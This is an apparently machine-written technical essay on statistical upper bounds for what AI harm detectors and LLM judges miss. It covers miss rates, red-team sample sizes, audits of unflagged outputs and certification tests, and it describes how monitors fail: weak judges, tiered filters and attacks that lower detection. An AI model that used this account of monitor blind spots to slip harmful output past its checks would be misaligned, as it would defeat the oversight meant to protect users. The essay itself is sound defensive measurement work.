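# Bounding what harm detectors miss: conservative detector bounds and robust risk envelopes for AI outputs

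## What harm detectors miss and what a bound must state

A harm detector is any procedure that labels or scores an AI output as harmful or not. It can be a small classifier trained on labelled examples, a large language model (LLM) acting as a judge under written instructions, a set of rules, or a person reading transcripts. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes a library of such detectors at IBM Research, each a compact model for one kind of harm. One is meant to flag text that leads to physical injury without appearing to, and the paper's example is advice to light a match to find a gas leak. A list of forbidden words would miss this advice because every word in it is ordinary.

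Developers use detectors to measure harmful outputs and to block them. To measure, they run a model on a set of prompts and report the share of outputs that the detector flags, as the IBM group did on two of its own benchmarks. To block, they put the detector between the model and the user. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that check the requests and outputs of Claude Fable 5 and, when one fires, send the request to a less capable model. Some detectors read only the request, and the same arithmetic applies to them with "harmful request" in place of "harmful output".

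A miss is a harmful output that the detector does not flag. Misses make the system look safer than it is, whether the detector is used for measurement or filtering. In measurement, a miss is counted as a safe output, which lowers the reported harm. In filtering, the output reaches the user and does not appear in the log of blocked material. False alarms are easier to notice because users complain about them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. On harmful and dual-use research content, Anthropic reported only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger". Misses are harder to measure because someone has to search for them among the outputs that were not flagged.

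The phrases "conservative detector bounds" and "robust risk envelopes" come from the abstract of Eslamimehr's *SAGE* (July 2026), which sets out a control architecture for high-risk generative AI. A conservative detector bound is an upper limit on what detectors miss that errs on the high side. A robust risk envelope is a ceiling on expected harm, calculated for the worst case over a range of plausible probabilities rather than from a single estimate. The mathematics is older and comes from reliability engineering, diagnostic testing and robust statistics.

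### One month of outputs

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000,000 outputs a month, and detector A flags 2,000 of them. The developer also has detectors B and C. The miss rates of A, B and C are at most 5%, 8% and 10%, respectively. The developer does not know how many harmful outputs the month contained, or how many of them got through.

The table fills in those unknowns for detector A only. Its counts are invented, chosen so that the flags total 2,000 and the miss rate equals its 5% limit.

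| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| **Harmless** | 1,050 | 997,950 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Every rate is one of these counts divided by another:

- The miss rate, *e*, is the share of harmful outputs that the detector fails to flag: 50 / 1,000 = 5%. Statisticians call it the false-negative rate.
- Sensitivity, *s*, is one minus the miss rate: 950 / 1,000 = 95%. Papers on machine learning often call it recall.
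- The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless outputs that the detector flags: 1,050 / 999,000, or about 0.1%. One minus this rate is the specificity.
- The flag rate, *p*, is the share of all outputs that the detector flags: 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.2%.
- The harm rate, *h*, is the share of all outputs that are harmful: 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1%.
- The undetected harm rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful and get past the whole detection system: 50 / 1,000,000 = 0.005%, or one output in 20,000.

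Only the bottom row is visible to the developer in an ordinary month. Filling in the rest takes labels from outside the detector.

The miss rate, the harm rate and the undetected harm rate are easy to confuse, and they can differ by orders of magnitude. The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that the detector misses, so it doesn't by itself measure how much harm reaches users. The undetected harm rate does, and with a single detector it equals the harm rate times the miss rate. If 0.1% of outputs are harmful and the detector misses 5% of those, 50 outputs in a million are harmful and undetected. If 2% of outputs were harmful, the same detector would let through 1,000 in a million. Conversely, with a harm rate of 0.1%, a detector that missed 80% of harmful outputs would still leave an undetected harm rate of only 0.08%, so a developer who quoted only the undetected harm rate could make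 a very poor detector sound excellent.

Published safety figures are often none of these three. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) defines its "unsafe rate" as the share of responses that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labels unsafe. This is a flag rate, which equals the harm rate only if there are as many misses as false alarms. In the table above, the flag rate is twice the harm rate.

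A weak detector makes a system look safer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in agents handling customer transactions. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true share is between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed false alarm rate. If it reports none, that result puts no upper limit on the true rate. These were service defects, not harms in general, but the same calculation applies to other harms.

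The choice of which outputs to label also matters. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of LLM judges on outputs produced under attack, used human labels for 6,642 outputs, all of which an automatic judge had already flagged. This choice is understandable, because labelling the unflagged outputs would have used up the budget on obvious refusals, but it limits the evidence about that first judge to the left-hand column of the table. That column shows what fraction of the judge's flags are correct (950 of 2,000 in the invented month). Calculating its miss rate also requires the 50 harmful outputs in the other column.

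Once B and C are running too, the main concern is a joint miss, which is a harmful output that all three detectors fail to flag. In the running case, a flag from any one of them blocks an output, so the undetected harm rate is the harm rate times the share of harmful outputs that all three miss. Real systems can combine detectors differently. The misuse monitor in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has two tiers. Fast classifiers select content on biological, chemical or cyber topics, and a slower reasoning model examines that content and decides whether to block it. Harmful content gets through this monitor if the first tier overlooks it *or* the second tier clears it. Adding a tier of this kind saves computation and spares harmless users, but it cannot lower the number of misses. A bound on undetected harm that assumes any flag blocks an output would therefore be too low for this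 monitor.

### Why the true rates stay uncertain

Some of the uncertainty comes from having too few samples. Suppose detector A's developers test it on 20 harmful outputs and it flags every one. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% would still get a perfect score 36% of the time (0.95^20), so the test can hardly distinguish it from a flawless one. Testing on more labelled harmful examples would reduce this uncertainty, but collecting more unlabelled traffic would not. A million unlabelled outputs are enough to estimate the flag count to within about 90 either side of 2,000 at the 95% level, but they don't show which harms the detector missed.

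Detector error is a separate problem, and it does not shrink as the number of outputs grows. A judge that misses a fifth of all harm will still miss a fifth after ten million outputs, so the reported rate converges on the wrong value. To correct for this, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a test set labelled only by the judge and a calibration set labelled by both people and the judge. The calibration set provides estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are used to correct the raw rate, and the final interval must include the sampling uncertainty from both sets. Even then, "error" means disagreement with a reference label, which the testers treat as correct. Achintalwar and colleagues stress that annotators differ over what counts as toxic or stigmatising, so a miss under one group's labels may be a correct pass under another's.

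The remaining source is a difference between test conditions and conditions of use. Achintalwar and colleagues found that their detectors did poorly on long outputs, and traced this to training data made up mostly of short utterances. The detectors also struggled with the evasive, wordy answers of heavily aligned models. Subject matter can have as large an effect. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports tests of three detectors as filters on harmful medical queries. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, a comparable classifier from Google, each blocked more than 98%. OpenAI's moderation endpoint blocked 46%, and the paper suggests this is because its training data did not cover heavily disguised medical harm. The endpoint's false alarm rate was close to zero, so a developer watching only for complaints would have had no warning of the misses.

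Deliberate attacks change the conditions further. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four judges from the literature on outputs from several attacks on several models, in a set balanced so that guessing would score 50%. Accuracy fell as low as 45% when the HarmBench judge assessed Llama-3.1-8B's outputs to plain harmful requests, but the same judge reached 58% on outputs from a larger Gemma model. An earlier judge had flagged every item, so the set probably over-represents hard cases, and these accuracies should not be read as miss rates. They are still good evidence that a judge's score on one model's outputs does not carry over to another's.

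### Confidence and worst cases

An upper confidence limit accounts for the shortage of samples. It is calculated from a sample using a method that gives a number at or above the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. If the developer drew a hundred fresh calibration sets and computed a limit from each, about 95 or more of the limits would be at or above the true miss rate. This does not mean that 95% of outputs are safe, or that the miss rate stays under the limit in 95% of months.

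The guarantee also holds for only one distribution, meaning one particular mix of topics, languages, users and attacks. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) define the miss rate as the probability that a guardrail passes an input, given that the input is malicious. They keep this rate below a chosen level with a stated probability over the draw of the calibration data, and they state explicitly that future inputs must come from the same distribution as that data.

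A robust limit holds for every distribution in a stated collection, called the ambiguity set, and unlike a confidence limit it has no confidence level. Suppose detector A misses 4% of harmful outputs in English and 24% in other languages. If 5% of the harmful outputs in the calibration data are in other languages, the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 5%. Collecting more data with that mix will bring a confidence limit down towards 5%. But if the share of other languages rises to a quarter, the miss rate becomes 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 24% = 9%, even though the detector has not changed. A limit that holds for every mix with up to a quarter in other languages has to be 9%, and one that holds for every possible mix has to be 24%.

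To state a robust limit, somebody has to choose the set of mixes it covers. If the set is too narrow, the real mix may fall outside it, and then the limit doesn't apply. If the set is too wide, the limit may be too high to be useful. The 4% and the 24% are also estimates from finite samples, so they still need confidence limits. A complete statement usually includes both the confidence level and the set, as in "with 95% confidence, the miss rate is at most X% for every mix in the set."

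The "at most 5%" for detector A is therefore incomplete. Eslamimehr calls such miss rates "measured inputs, not correctness assumptions", so whoever measures them is responsible for their accuracy; the formulas do not correct a badly measured 5%. A complete claim might be that, of the outputs expert reviewers would label harmful in traffic with the same mix as the calibration data, detector A fails to flag at most 5%, with 95% confidence. B and C each need a similar statement, and none of the three specifies how often the detectors miss the same output.

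## Bounding one detector's miss rate from labelled examples

To support a claim such as "detector A misses at most 5%", the developer runs the detector on *n* outputs that reviewers have labelled harmful and counts the misses, *x*. The observed miss rate, *x*/*n*, is a poor upper limit because it falls below the true rate in roughly half of all samples. A confidence limit adds a margin, which shrinks as the sample grows.

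### From a count of misses to a limit

The standard method comes from a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. Take a candidate miss rate *u* and calculate how often a detector with that rate would make *x* misses or fewer on *n* harmful outputs. If the candidate is low, this happens often. Raising the candidate makes it rarer, and the limit is the candidate at which the chance has fallen to a small number α, usually 5%:

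Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · u^k · (1 − u)^(n − k) = α

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs out of n. A detector with a miss rate above *u* would have this few misses less than 5% of the time. This gives the guarantee, because the limit can fall below the true miss rate only if the sample has so few misses that the chance of getting that few or fewer was less than 5%.

With no misses, only the first term of the sum remains, so (1 − u)^n = α and u = 1 − α^(1/n). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small drug trials in which no patient has the side effect under study. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so at 95% confidence u is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

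If a detector flags all of 300 harmful outputs, the exact limit on its miss rate is 0.99%, and the rule of three gives 1.0%. Many software packages return a two-sided interval by default, which leaves 2.5% on each side and raises the upper limit to 1.2%. If a detector misses 10 of 500 harmful outputs, its observed miss rate is 2% and the limit is about 3.4%. The perfect score on 20 harmful outputs from the previous section gives a limit of 14%, nearly three times the 5% that the developer wants to claim for detector A. Carter and Woolson repeat an old warning that zero false negatives in a small diagnostic study encourage unreasonable optimism.

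The formula can also be used to plan how many harmful outputs to test. A limit of 5% requires 59 harmful outputs with no misses, and a limit of 1% requires 299. However, a detector with a true miss rate of 2% would catch all 59 only 30% of the time, so it would usually fail the test even though its miss rate is well below 5%. With 500 harmful outputs, the developer can accept up to 16 misses and still report a limit below 5%, and the same detector would pass about 97% of the time.

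The calculation assumes that the developer fixed *n* in advance, that the harmful outputs are independent random draws from the population the claim covers, and that the labels are correct. In practice, the second assumption is the hardest to meet.

### What a clean red-team result establishes

The same equation bounds a model's harm rate if *n* counts test prompts and *x* counts harmful responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to red-team evaluations, in which testers send prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. The table shows the limit on the harm rate when no response is harmful, and how often models with three different true harm rates would get that result. The sizes 520 and 2,100 match two public test suites, AdvBench and a subset of SafetyBench.

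| Prompts, none harmful | 95% upper limit | Clean result if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% |

A developer who finds no harmful outputs from 520 prompts can claim a harm rate below about 1 in 174. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass the same test more often than not, and at a million outputs a month it would produce about 1,000 harmful ones. The developer would need 2,995 prompts to keep that model's chance of passing below 5%.

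Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should shift belief from a given harm rate towards half that rate. With 520 prompts, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, which is hardly any evidence for the lower rate. For 1% against 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. These ratios support Kaur's conclusion that present benchmarks are large enough for common harms but orders of magnitude too small for rare ones.

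All of these figures treat the prompts as independent trials. An expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each one to the last response, has run one trial by Kaur's count, because the probes depend on one another. The limits also apply only to prompts like those in the test. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI models write new responses to about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, and compared the rates of undesirable behaviour with those in current ChatGPT traffic. The predictions from the public conversations were off by a factor of roughly three on average. In six categories tied to tool use and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest.

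### Why harmful examples are scarce

To test a detector for misses, the developer needs outputs known to be harmful, and random sampling yields few of them. At the 0.1% harm rate of the running case, reviewers would have to label about 300,000 random outputs to find 300 harmful ones.

Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) ran into this shortage in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, when they audited the default moderation system of Bluesky, a social network. The sampling problem is the same for users' posts as for a model's outputs. The team labelled 1,000 random posts and judged 27 of them harmful. The system had flagged 6 of the 27, so the observed miss rate was 78%. With so few cases, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is about 90%, and the 1,000 labels established little more than that misses were common.

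Harmful examples are far easier to find among outputs the detector has flagged, but none of these can be a miss. Singh and colleagues also labelled 1,000 flagged posts and agreed with the system on 837 of them. A careless tester could count these as 837 harmful posts with no misses and calculate an upper limit of 0.4% on the miss rate, even though the system missed most of the harm in the random sample.

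Singh and colleagues used a targeted search to find harmful posts that a detection system had missed. For each of 336 flagged image posts, they retrieved the most similar unflagged post, and they found 36 harmful posts among these. In 22 cases, the underlying classifier had scored the image just below the system's threshold. In the other 14, it had given high scores in categories that the system's rules ignored. Such a search is useful for repairing a detector, but it gives no upper limit on the miss rate because it would never find harm that resembles nothing already flagged. Developers can also write harmful examples themselves, but the resulting limit applies only to examples of that kind.

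In medicine, this problem is called verification bias. Patients usually have a biopsy after a positive scan but not after a negative one. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan's sensitivity appears to be 50/55, or 91%. Scaling the biopsy results up to each full group gives about 67 diseased patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, so the sensitivity is about 57%.

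This correction removes the bias if the biopsied patients are typical of their group, but the corrected figure depends heavily on a handful of cases. The estimate would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found disease in two patients, 87% if they had found it in one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers cite a cervical cancer study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% from a sample with no false negatives; a single false negative would have lowered it to 70%. An upper confidence limit is much less fragile. Even when 40 biopsies find no disease, the limit allows for about 29 diseased patients among the 400, and so for a sensitivity as low as 70% if the 67 is correct.

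### Several outputs from one prompt

When harmful outputs are hard to come by, it is tempting to generate many from each prompt that works. The sample grows quickly this way, but the information in it does not. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) sets out the reason for a test with 200 prompts and 8 responses to each. If *K* is the number of responses per prompt, the variance of one prompt's average score is

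(variance between prompts) + (average variance within a prompt) / K

More responses per prompt reduce only the part that is divided by *K*. If a detector misses every harmful output from one prompt in twenty and none from the others, all of the variation is between prompts, and another hundred outputs from each prompt would tell the developer nothing more about the miss rate. If the detector instead missed 5% of the harmful outputs from every prompt, an extra output from an existing prompt would be as informative as one from a new prompt. Real detectors fall somewhere between these two cases.

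Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. Dividing the sample size by this number gives the effective sample size. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, reports 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. With a correlation of 0.171, the design effect was 5.15, so the responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. The paper's confidence intervals treat all 8,830 as independent, which makes them too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. The loss can be much larger. For one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), counting every row as independent would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

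The Clopper-Pearson equation needs a whole number of independent trials, so it is not correct simply to put the effective sample size into it. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the rate vary from prompt to prompt. A cruder method is to keep only one random output per prompt. If a detector catches all of 300 harmful outputs but these came from only 30 prompts, the upper limit on the miss rate is then 9.5%, not 1.0%. If the prompts are paraphrases of a few templates, the same reasoning applies to the templates.

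Published figures often omit information needed to calculate such bounds. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of bad responses among the 1,640. The rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, is therefore unknown.

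### Auditing what gets through

A developer who mainly wants to limit undetected harm can measure it without knowing any detector's miss rate. Reviewers label a random sample of the outputs that the whole system let through and count the harmful ones.

Lawyers have used this audit for years to check searches through large document collections. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* (2018), a dispute over drug prices, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered it. The parties had agreed to search millions of documents by keyword, and the plaintiffs wanted a random sample from the null set, which is the documents that matched no keyword. The share of relevant documents in the null set is called elusion. The defendants objected to the expense but offered no evidence of it, and the court held that sampling was a reasonable way to learn how much the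 search had missed.

For AI outputs, elusion is the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful. Multiplying it by the unflagged share of traffic, 1 − *p*, gives the undetected harm rate. In the running case with detector A alone, elusion is 50 in 998,000. Almost all traffic is unflagged, so the two rates are both about 0.005%.

The audit's great advantage is that it assumes little about the detectors. It works for any number of detectors, even if they all fail on the same outputs, and whether one flag blocks an output or several must agree. The sample comes from the outputs that got through, so the count of harmful outputs already reflects these conditions. The audit still needs a random sample and reviewers who can recognise the harm, and its result applies only to the traffic from which the sample came.

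The drawback is the number of labels required. By the rule of three, showing that the undetected harm rate is below *x* takes about 3/*x* labelled outputs if none of them is harmful. The requirement rises to about 4.7/*x* if one is harmful and 6.3/*x* if two are. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, reviewers would have to label 30,000 outputs and find no harmful ones. The system in the running case, whose true rate is 0.005%, would pass that test only about 22% of the time.

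Smaller audits can be nearly useless when harm is rare. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that lawyers have an odd preference for samples of 2,399 documents, the number that estimates elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. If 2,399 unflagged outputs contain no harm, the upper limit on the harm rate among unflagged outputs is 0.125%. That is above the running case's harm rate of 0.1% before any detector acts, so this audit could not show that the detectors had any effect.

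Repeating an audit until it passes also weakens the guarantee. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common routine in which reviewers sample the unread documents, stop if none is relevant, and otherwise use the sample as training data and try again later. A developer who patches a detector after each failed audit does much the same. If the undetected harm rate stays at the limit, the detector has a 5% chance of passing each audit and about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. One remedy is to plan the number of audits in advance and divide the 5% among them. Five audits at 99% confidence each keep the overall risk within 5%, but each requires about 4.6/*x* labels.

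Weighted sampling can reduce the labelling needed to find rare violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs every day. It selects items with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a model's risk score, plus a small constant so that low-scoring items can also be selected. The estimate then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its selection probability, which corrects for the oversampling of risky content.

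This helps an audit of misses only if the risk score ranks the missed harms above ordinary content. A harm that gets a low score will rarely enter the sample, and when it does, its large weight makes the estimate jump. The method also does not replace an exact limit for a sample with no violations. Dobi and colleagues report the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and for such a sample their formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%.

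The audit can also bound the miss rate if reviewers label the flagged outputs as well. In the running case, they would find 950 harmful outputs among the 2,000 that detector A flagged. Suppose that an audit of 30,000 unflagged outputs finds no harm, which implies at most about 100 undetected harmful outputs in the month. Detector A's miss rate over that month is then at most 100 / 1,050, or 9.5%, with 95% confidence. This bound requires 32,000 labels, compared with a million to find every harmful output in the month, but it is too high to support the 5% claim.

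### Bounds that rest on a detector's labels

Labelling examples with another detector saves money. Sheahan and Carroll could look for behaviours as rare as 0.001% because they used a language model to grade all of the roughly 100,000 responses. The resulting limits apply to responses the grader labels undesirable, which may differ from those a careful person would consider harmful.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a rigorous bound on the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. Because the claim concerns that prompt alone, repeated generations are independent samples and Clopper-Pearson applies directly. The resulting interval isn't very informative when harm is rare. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. With a limit of 1,000 generated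 tokens (word fragments) and the most random setting tested, the interval ran from 0 to 5.2%.

To get a lower bound above zero, Nazeri and colleagues treat all possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The model supplies each token's probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the text so far. The algorithm explores the paths that look most likely to turn harmful. When the detector labels a partial response harmful, the algorithm adds that path's probability to a running total and stops exploring there, because every continuation of a harmful beginning counts as harmful by definition. The total cannot exceed the probability of all harmful responses, however badly the algorithm chooses its paths, so this lower bound holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. In the test above, it was about 4 in 10 million.

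"Harmful" here means whatever the detector labels harmful. The method accepts any detector, including human moderators, but most of the experiments used short lists of keywords. The list for the explosive named three acids. The list for a prompt about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi named three software tools, including Scapy, a general networking package. Some responses called such hacking illegal and then named Scapy as a package for "network-related tasks". The detector counted these as harmful, though many reviewers would label them harmless.

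False alarms like these can make the lower bound false, because the total then includes the probability of harmless responses and may exceed the true probability of harm. Misses only make the lower bound looser, but they can make an upper limit false. False alarms make an upper limit looser. If the model described the explosive in another language, or used chemical formulas instead of the acids' names, the keyword list would label the response harmless, and the 5.2% would not account for it.

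## Turning a flag rate into an upper bound on the harm rate

When harm is rare, auditing the outputs that the detector didn't flag takes tens of thousands of labels. Measuring the flag rate takes no extra work, because the detector already runs on every output. A developer who knows the detector's error rates can infer the harm rate from the flag rate.

Flags come from two groups of outputs. Harmful outputs are a share *h* of the traffic, and the detector flags a share *s* of them. Harmless outputs are the remaining 1 − *h*, and the detector flags a share *f* of those. The flag rate is the sum:

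p = s · h + f · (1 − h)

Solving for the harm rate gives

h = (p − f) / (s − f)

With detector A's figures from the running case (*p* = 0.2%, *s* = 95%, *f* = 0.105%), this gives the true harm rate of 0.1%. The correction is named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for disease screening. It works only if *s* is larger than *f*. A detector that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often has the same flag rate whatever the harm rate is.

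The Rogan-Gladen formula gives an estimate, which can fall below the truth as easily as above it. For an upper bound, the cautious choice is to set *f* to zero. A higher false alarm rate attributes more of the flags to harmless outputs and so lowers the answer, which means that zero gives the highest harm rate consistent with the flags:

h ≤ p / s

This bound also follows from the fact that correct flags, *s* · *h*, cannot outnumber all flags, so the developer does not need to measure *f*. Because *p* and *s* are both estimated from samples, the developer has to use the upper confidence limit of *p* and the lower confidence limit of *s*. Either limit can fail, but if each holds with 97.5% confidence, the bound holds with at least 95%. Showing that *s* is at least 95% takes 72 harmful outputs with no misses at 97.5% confidence, compared with 59 at 95% confidence.

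For 2,000 flags in 1,000,000 outputs, the upper limit on the flag rate is 0.209%. Dividing by 0.95 gives a harm rate of at most 0.22%. That is more than twice the true rate, mainly because the bound counts the 1,050 false alarms as harm. Multiplying by the largest possible miss rate, 5%, gives at most 110 undetected harmful outputs in the month, compared with the true number of 50.

The bound is much worse for a weak detector:

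| Lower limit on sensitivity | Upper bound on harm rate | Upper bound on undetected harmful outputs per million |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.22% | 110 |
| 80% | 0.26% | 520 |
| 50% | 0.42% | 2,090 |
| 20% | 1.05% | 8,360 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the bound on the harm rate grows almost fivefold and the bound on undetected harm grows 76-fold. An error in *s* therefore affects a claim about how much harm reaches users far more than a claim about how often the model produces harmful outputs.

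### Certifying a model against a ceiling

Setting *f* to zero wastes information if the detector raises many false alarms. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates *f* and uses it in a pass-or-fail test, which certifies that a model's failure rate is below a chosen ceiling, *c*. The test is designed to certify a model whose failure rate is at or above *c* no more than 5% of the time.

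Like the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the test estimates *s* and *f* from a small set with human labels and applies them to a large set labelled only by an LLM judge. In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, these sets have 100 and 10,000 outputs. The next step is to calculate the flag rate that a model exactly at the ceiling would produce, p_c = s · c + f · (1 − c), and to subtract a safety margin:

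threshold = p_c − 1.645 · √[ p_c(1 − p_c)/N + c² · s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − c)² · f(1 − f)/n₀ ]

The model passes if the judge's flag rate on the large set is below this threshold. Here *N* is the size of the large set, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and non-failures in the small set. The term with *N* allows for chance variation in the flags, and the other two terms allow for errors in the estimates of *s* and *f*.

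Feng and colleagues claim "finite-sample" control of false certification in the abstract, but their theorem is weaker. It limits the error to 5% plus a remainder of unstated size that shrinks as the square roots of *N*, n₁ and n₀ grow. The proof approximates the counts with a normal distribution, which they acknowledge may be imprecise for very small calibration sets or rare failures. They suggest Clopper-Pearson limits as a future remedy.

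When harm is rare, the problem can arise even with a fairly large calibration set. Suppose 300 labelled outputs include three harmful ones, the expected number at a harm rate of 1%. The judge's true sensitivity is 50%, and it never raises a false alarm. It has a one in eight chance of catching all three. If it does, the estimate of *s* is 100%, the term with n₁ is zero, and the margin no longer allows for error in *s*. With a ceiling of 1% and 10,000 judge labels, a model exactly at the ceiling will then almost certainly pass, so its chance of false certification is about 12.5%, not 5%.

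The paper's experiments fall outside this regime. The test certified the error rate of small models used as toxicity classifiers on two collections of online comments, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive. It also certified how often the model Alpaca-7B responded unsafely on SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses with human safety labels. Across 1,000 random draws per setting, the false certification rate stayed at about the 5% target. When the judge was good, the test also passed acceptable models more often than a test using only the human labels.

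The estimated false alarm rate varied widely between draws. The paper shows four draws of 25 human-labelled tweets, chosen to show the two tests disagreeing, all with the same classifier and judge. The estimates were 0%, 8%, 16% and 53%. In the 53% draw, the test certified the classifier's error rate as below 30% when it was 41%, because the inflated estimate of *f* had raised the threshold.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human-labeled set. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and flags 10% of non-failures, and the ceiling on the failure rate is 25%. By the paper's formulas, with 100 human labels alone, a model has an even chance of passing if its true failure rate is about 18%. Adding 10,000 judge labels raises this rate to about 19%. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, it would be 24%. Feng and colleagues call the difference between 19% and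 24% the oracle gap, and more judge labels cannot close it.

We can narrow the gap by restricting *s* and *f* to ranges we believe in advance, for example by assuming that the judge catches at least 80% of failures. This makes the test more likely to pass an acceptable model, but the test may certify unsafe models too often if the judge is worse than assumed.

### Why rare harms are harder

A ceiling of 25% is of little use for serious harms. Suppose instead that the ceiling is 0.1% and the detector flags 1% of harmless outputs, a rate the developer estimates from 1,000 harmless examples. Assume, generously, that the developer knows that *s* is 95% and has unlimited unlabelled traffic.

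A model that never produces harm has a flag rate of 1.00%, and a model at the ceiling has a flag rate of 1.09%. The test has to distinguish the two, but the uncertainty in *f* alone requires a margin of 0.52 percentage points, which puts the threshold at about 0.58%. The harmless model therefore fails unless the calibration sample contains at least 16 false alarms instead of the expected 10, which happens about one time in twenty. For an even chance of passing, the developer would need about 30,000 harmless examples. People could reach the same conclusion without a detector by labeling 2,995 random outputs and finding no harm.

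A low false alarm rate doesn't necessarily solve this. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge improves on human labels alone, and detector A fails it in the running case with a ceiling of 0.2%. Detector A's false alarm rate is about as small as the harm rate, so both take about the same number of labels to estimate. The conservative bound, *p*/*s*, doesn't require estimating the false alarm rate *f*, but it can never go below about 1.05% for the detector that flags 1% of harmless outputs.

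Reviewing the flagged outputs by hand removes the problem. If *v* is the share of flags that reviewers confirm as harmful, then *v* = *s* · *h* / *p*, an identity that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, obtain from Bayes' rule. Rearranged, it becomes

h = p · v / s

The bound no longer depends on the false alarm rate, because reviewers have removed the false alarms. In the example with a harmless model, suppose they check a random 1,000 of the flagged outputs and find no harm. The confirmed share is then at most about 0.4%, and the harm rate is at most about 0.4% × 1% / 0.95, or 0.004%. So 1,000 labels, which were far too few to estimate *f*, are enough to show that the model's harm rate is far below the ceiling.

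If reviewers checked all 2,000 flags in the running case and confirmed 950, the bound on the harm rate would fall from 0.22% to 0.107%, allowing for sampling error, and the bound on undetected harm would fall from 110 outputs to 53. The audit in the previous section needed 30,000 labels to reach a limit of about 100, but it assumed nothing about sensitivity. The figure of 53 depends on *s* being at least 95%, which reviewing flags cannot test.

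### Prediction-powered inference

A different family of methods doesn't estimate *s* or *f* at all. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's flag rate on the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled set:

h ≈ (flag rate on the large set) − (flag rate on the labelled set − human harm rate on the labelled set)

If the judge flags 3% of the labelled outputs and people find harm in 2%, the method subtracts one percentage point from the flag rate on the large set. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

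h ≈ (human harm rate on the labelled set) + λ · (flag rate on the large set − flag rate on the labelled set)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 leaves the judge out. PPI++ uses the λ that minimises the variance, so a useless judge gets almost no weight. The Rogan-Gladen formula instead divides by *s* − *f*, which magnifies sampling error when the judge is weak.

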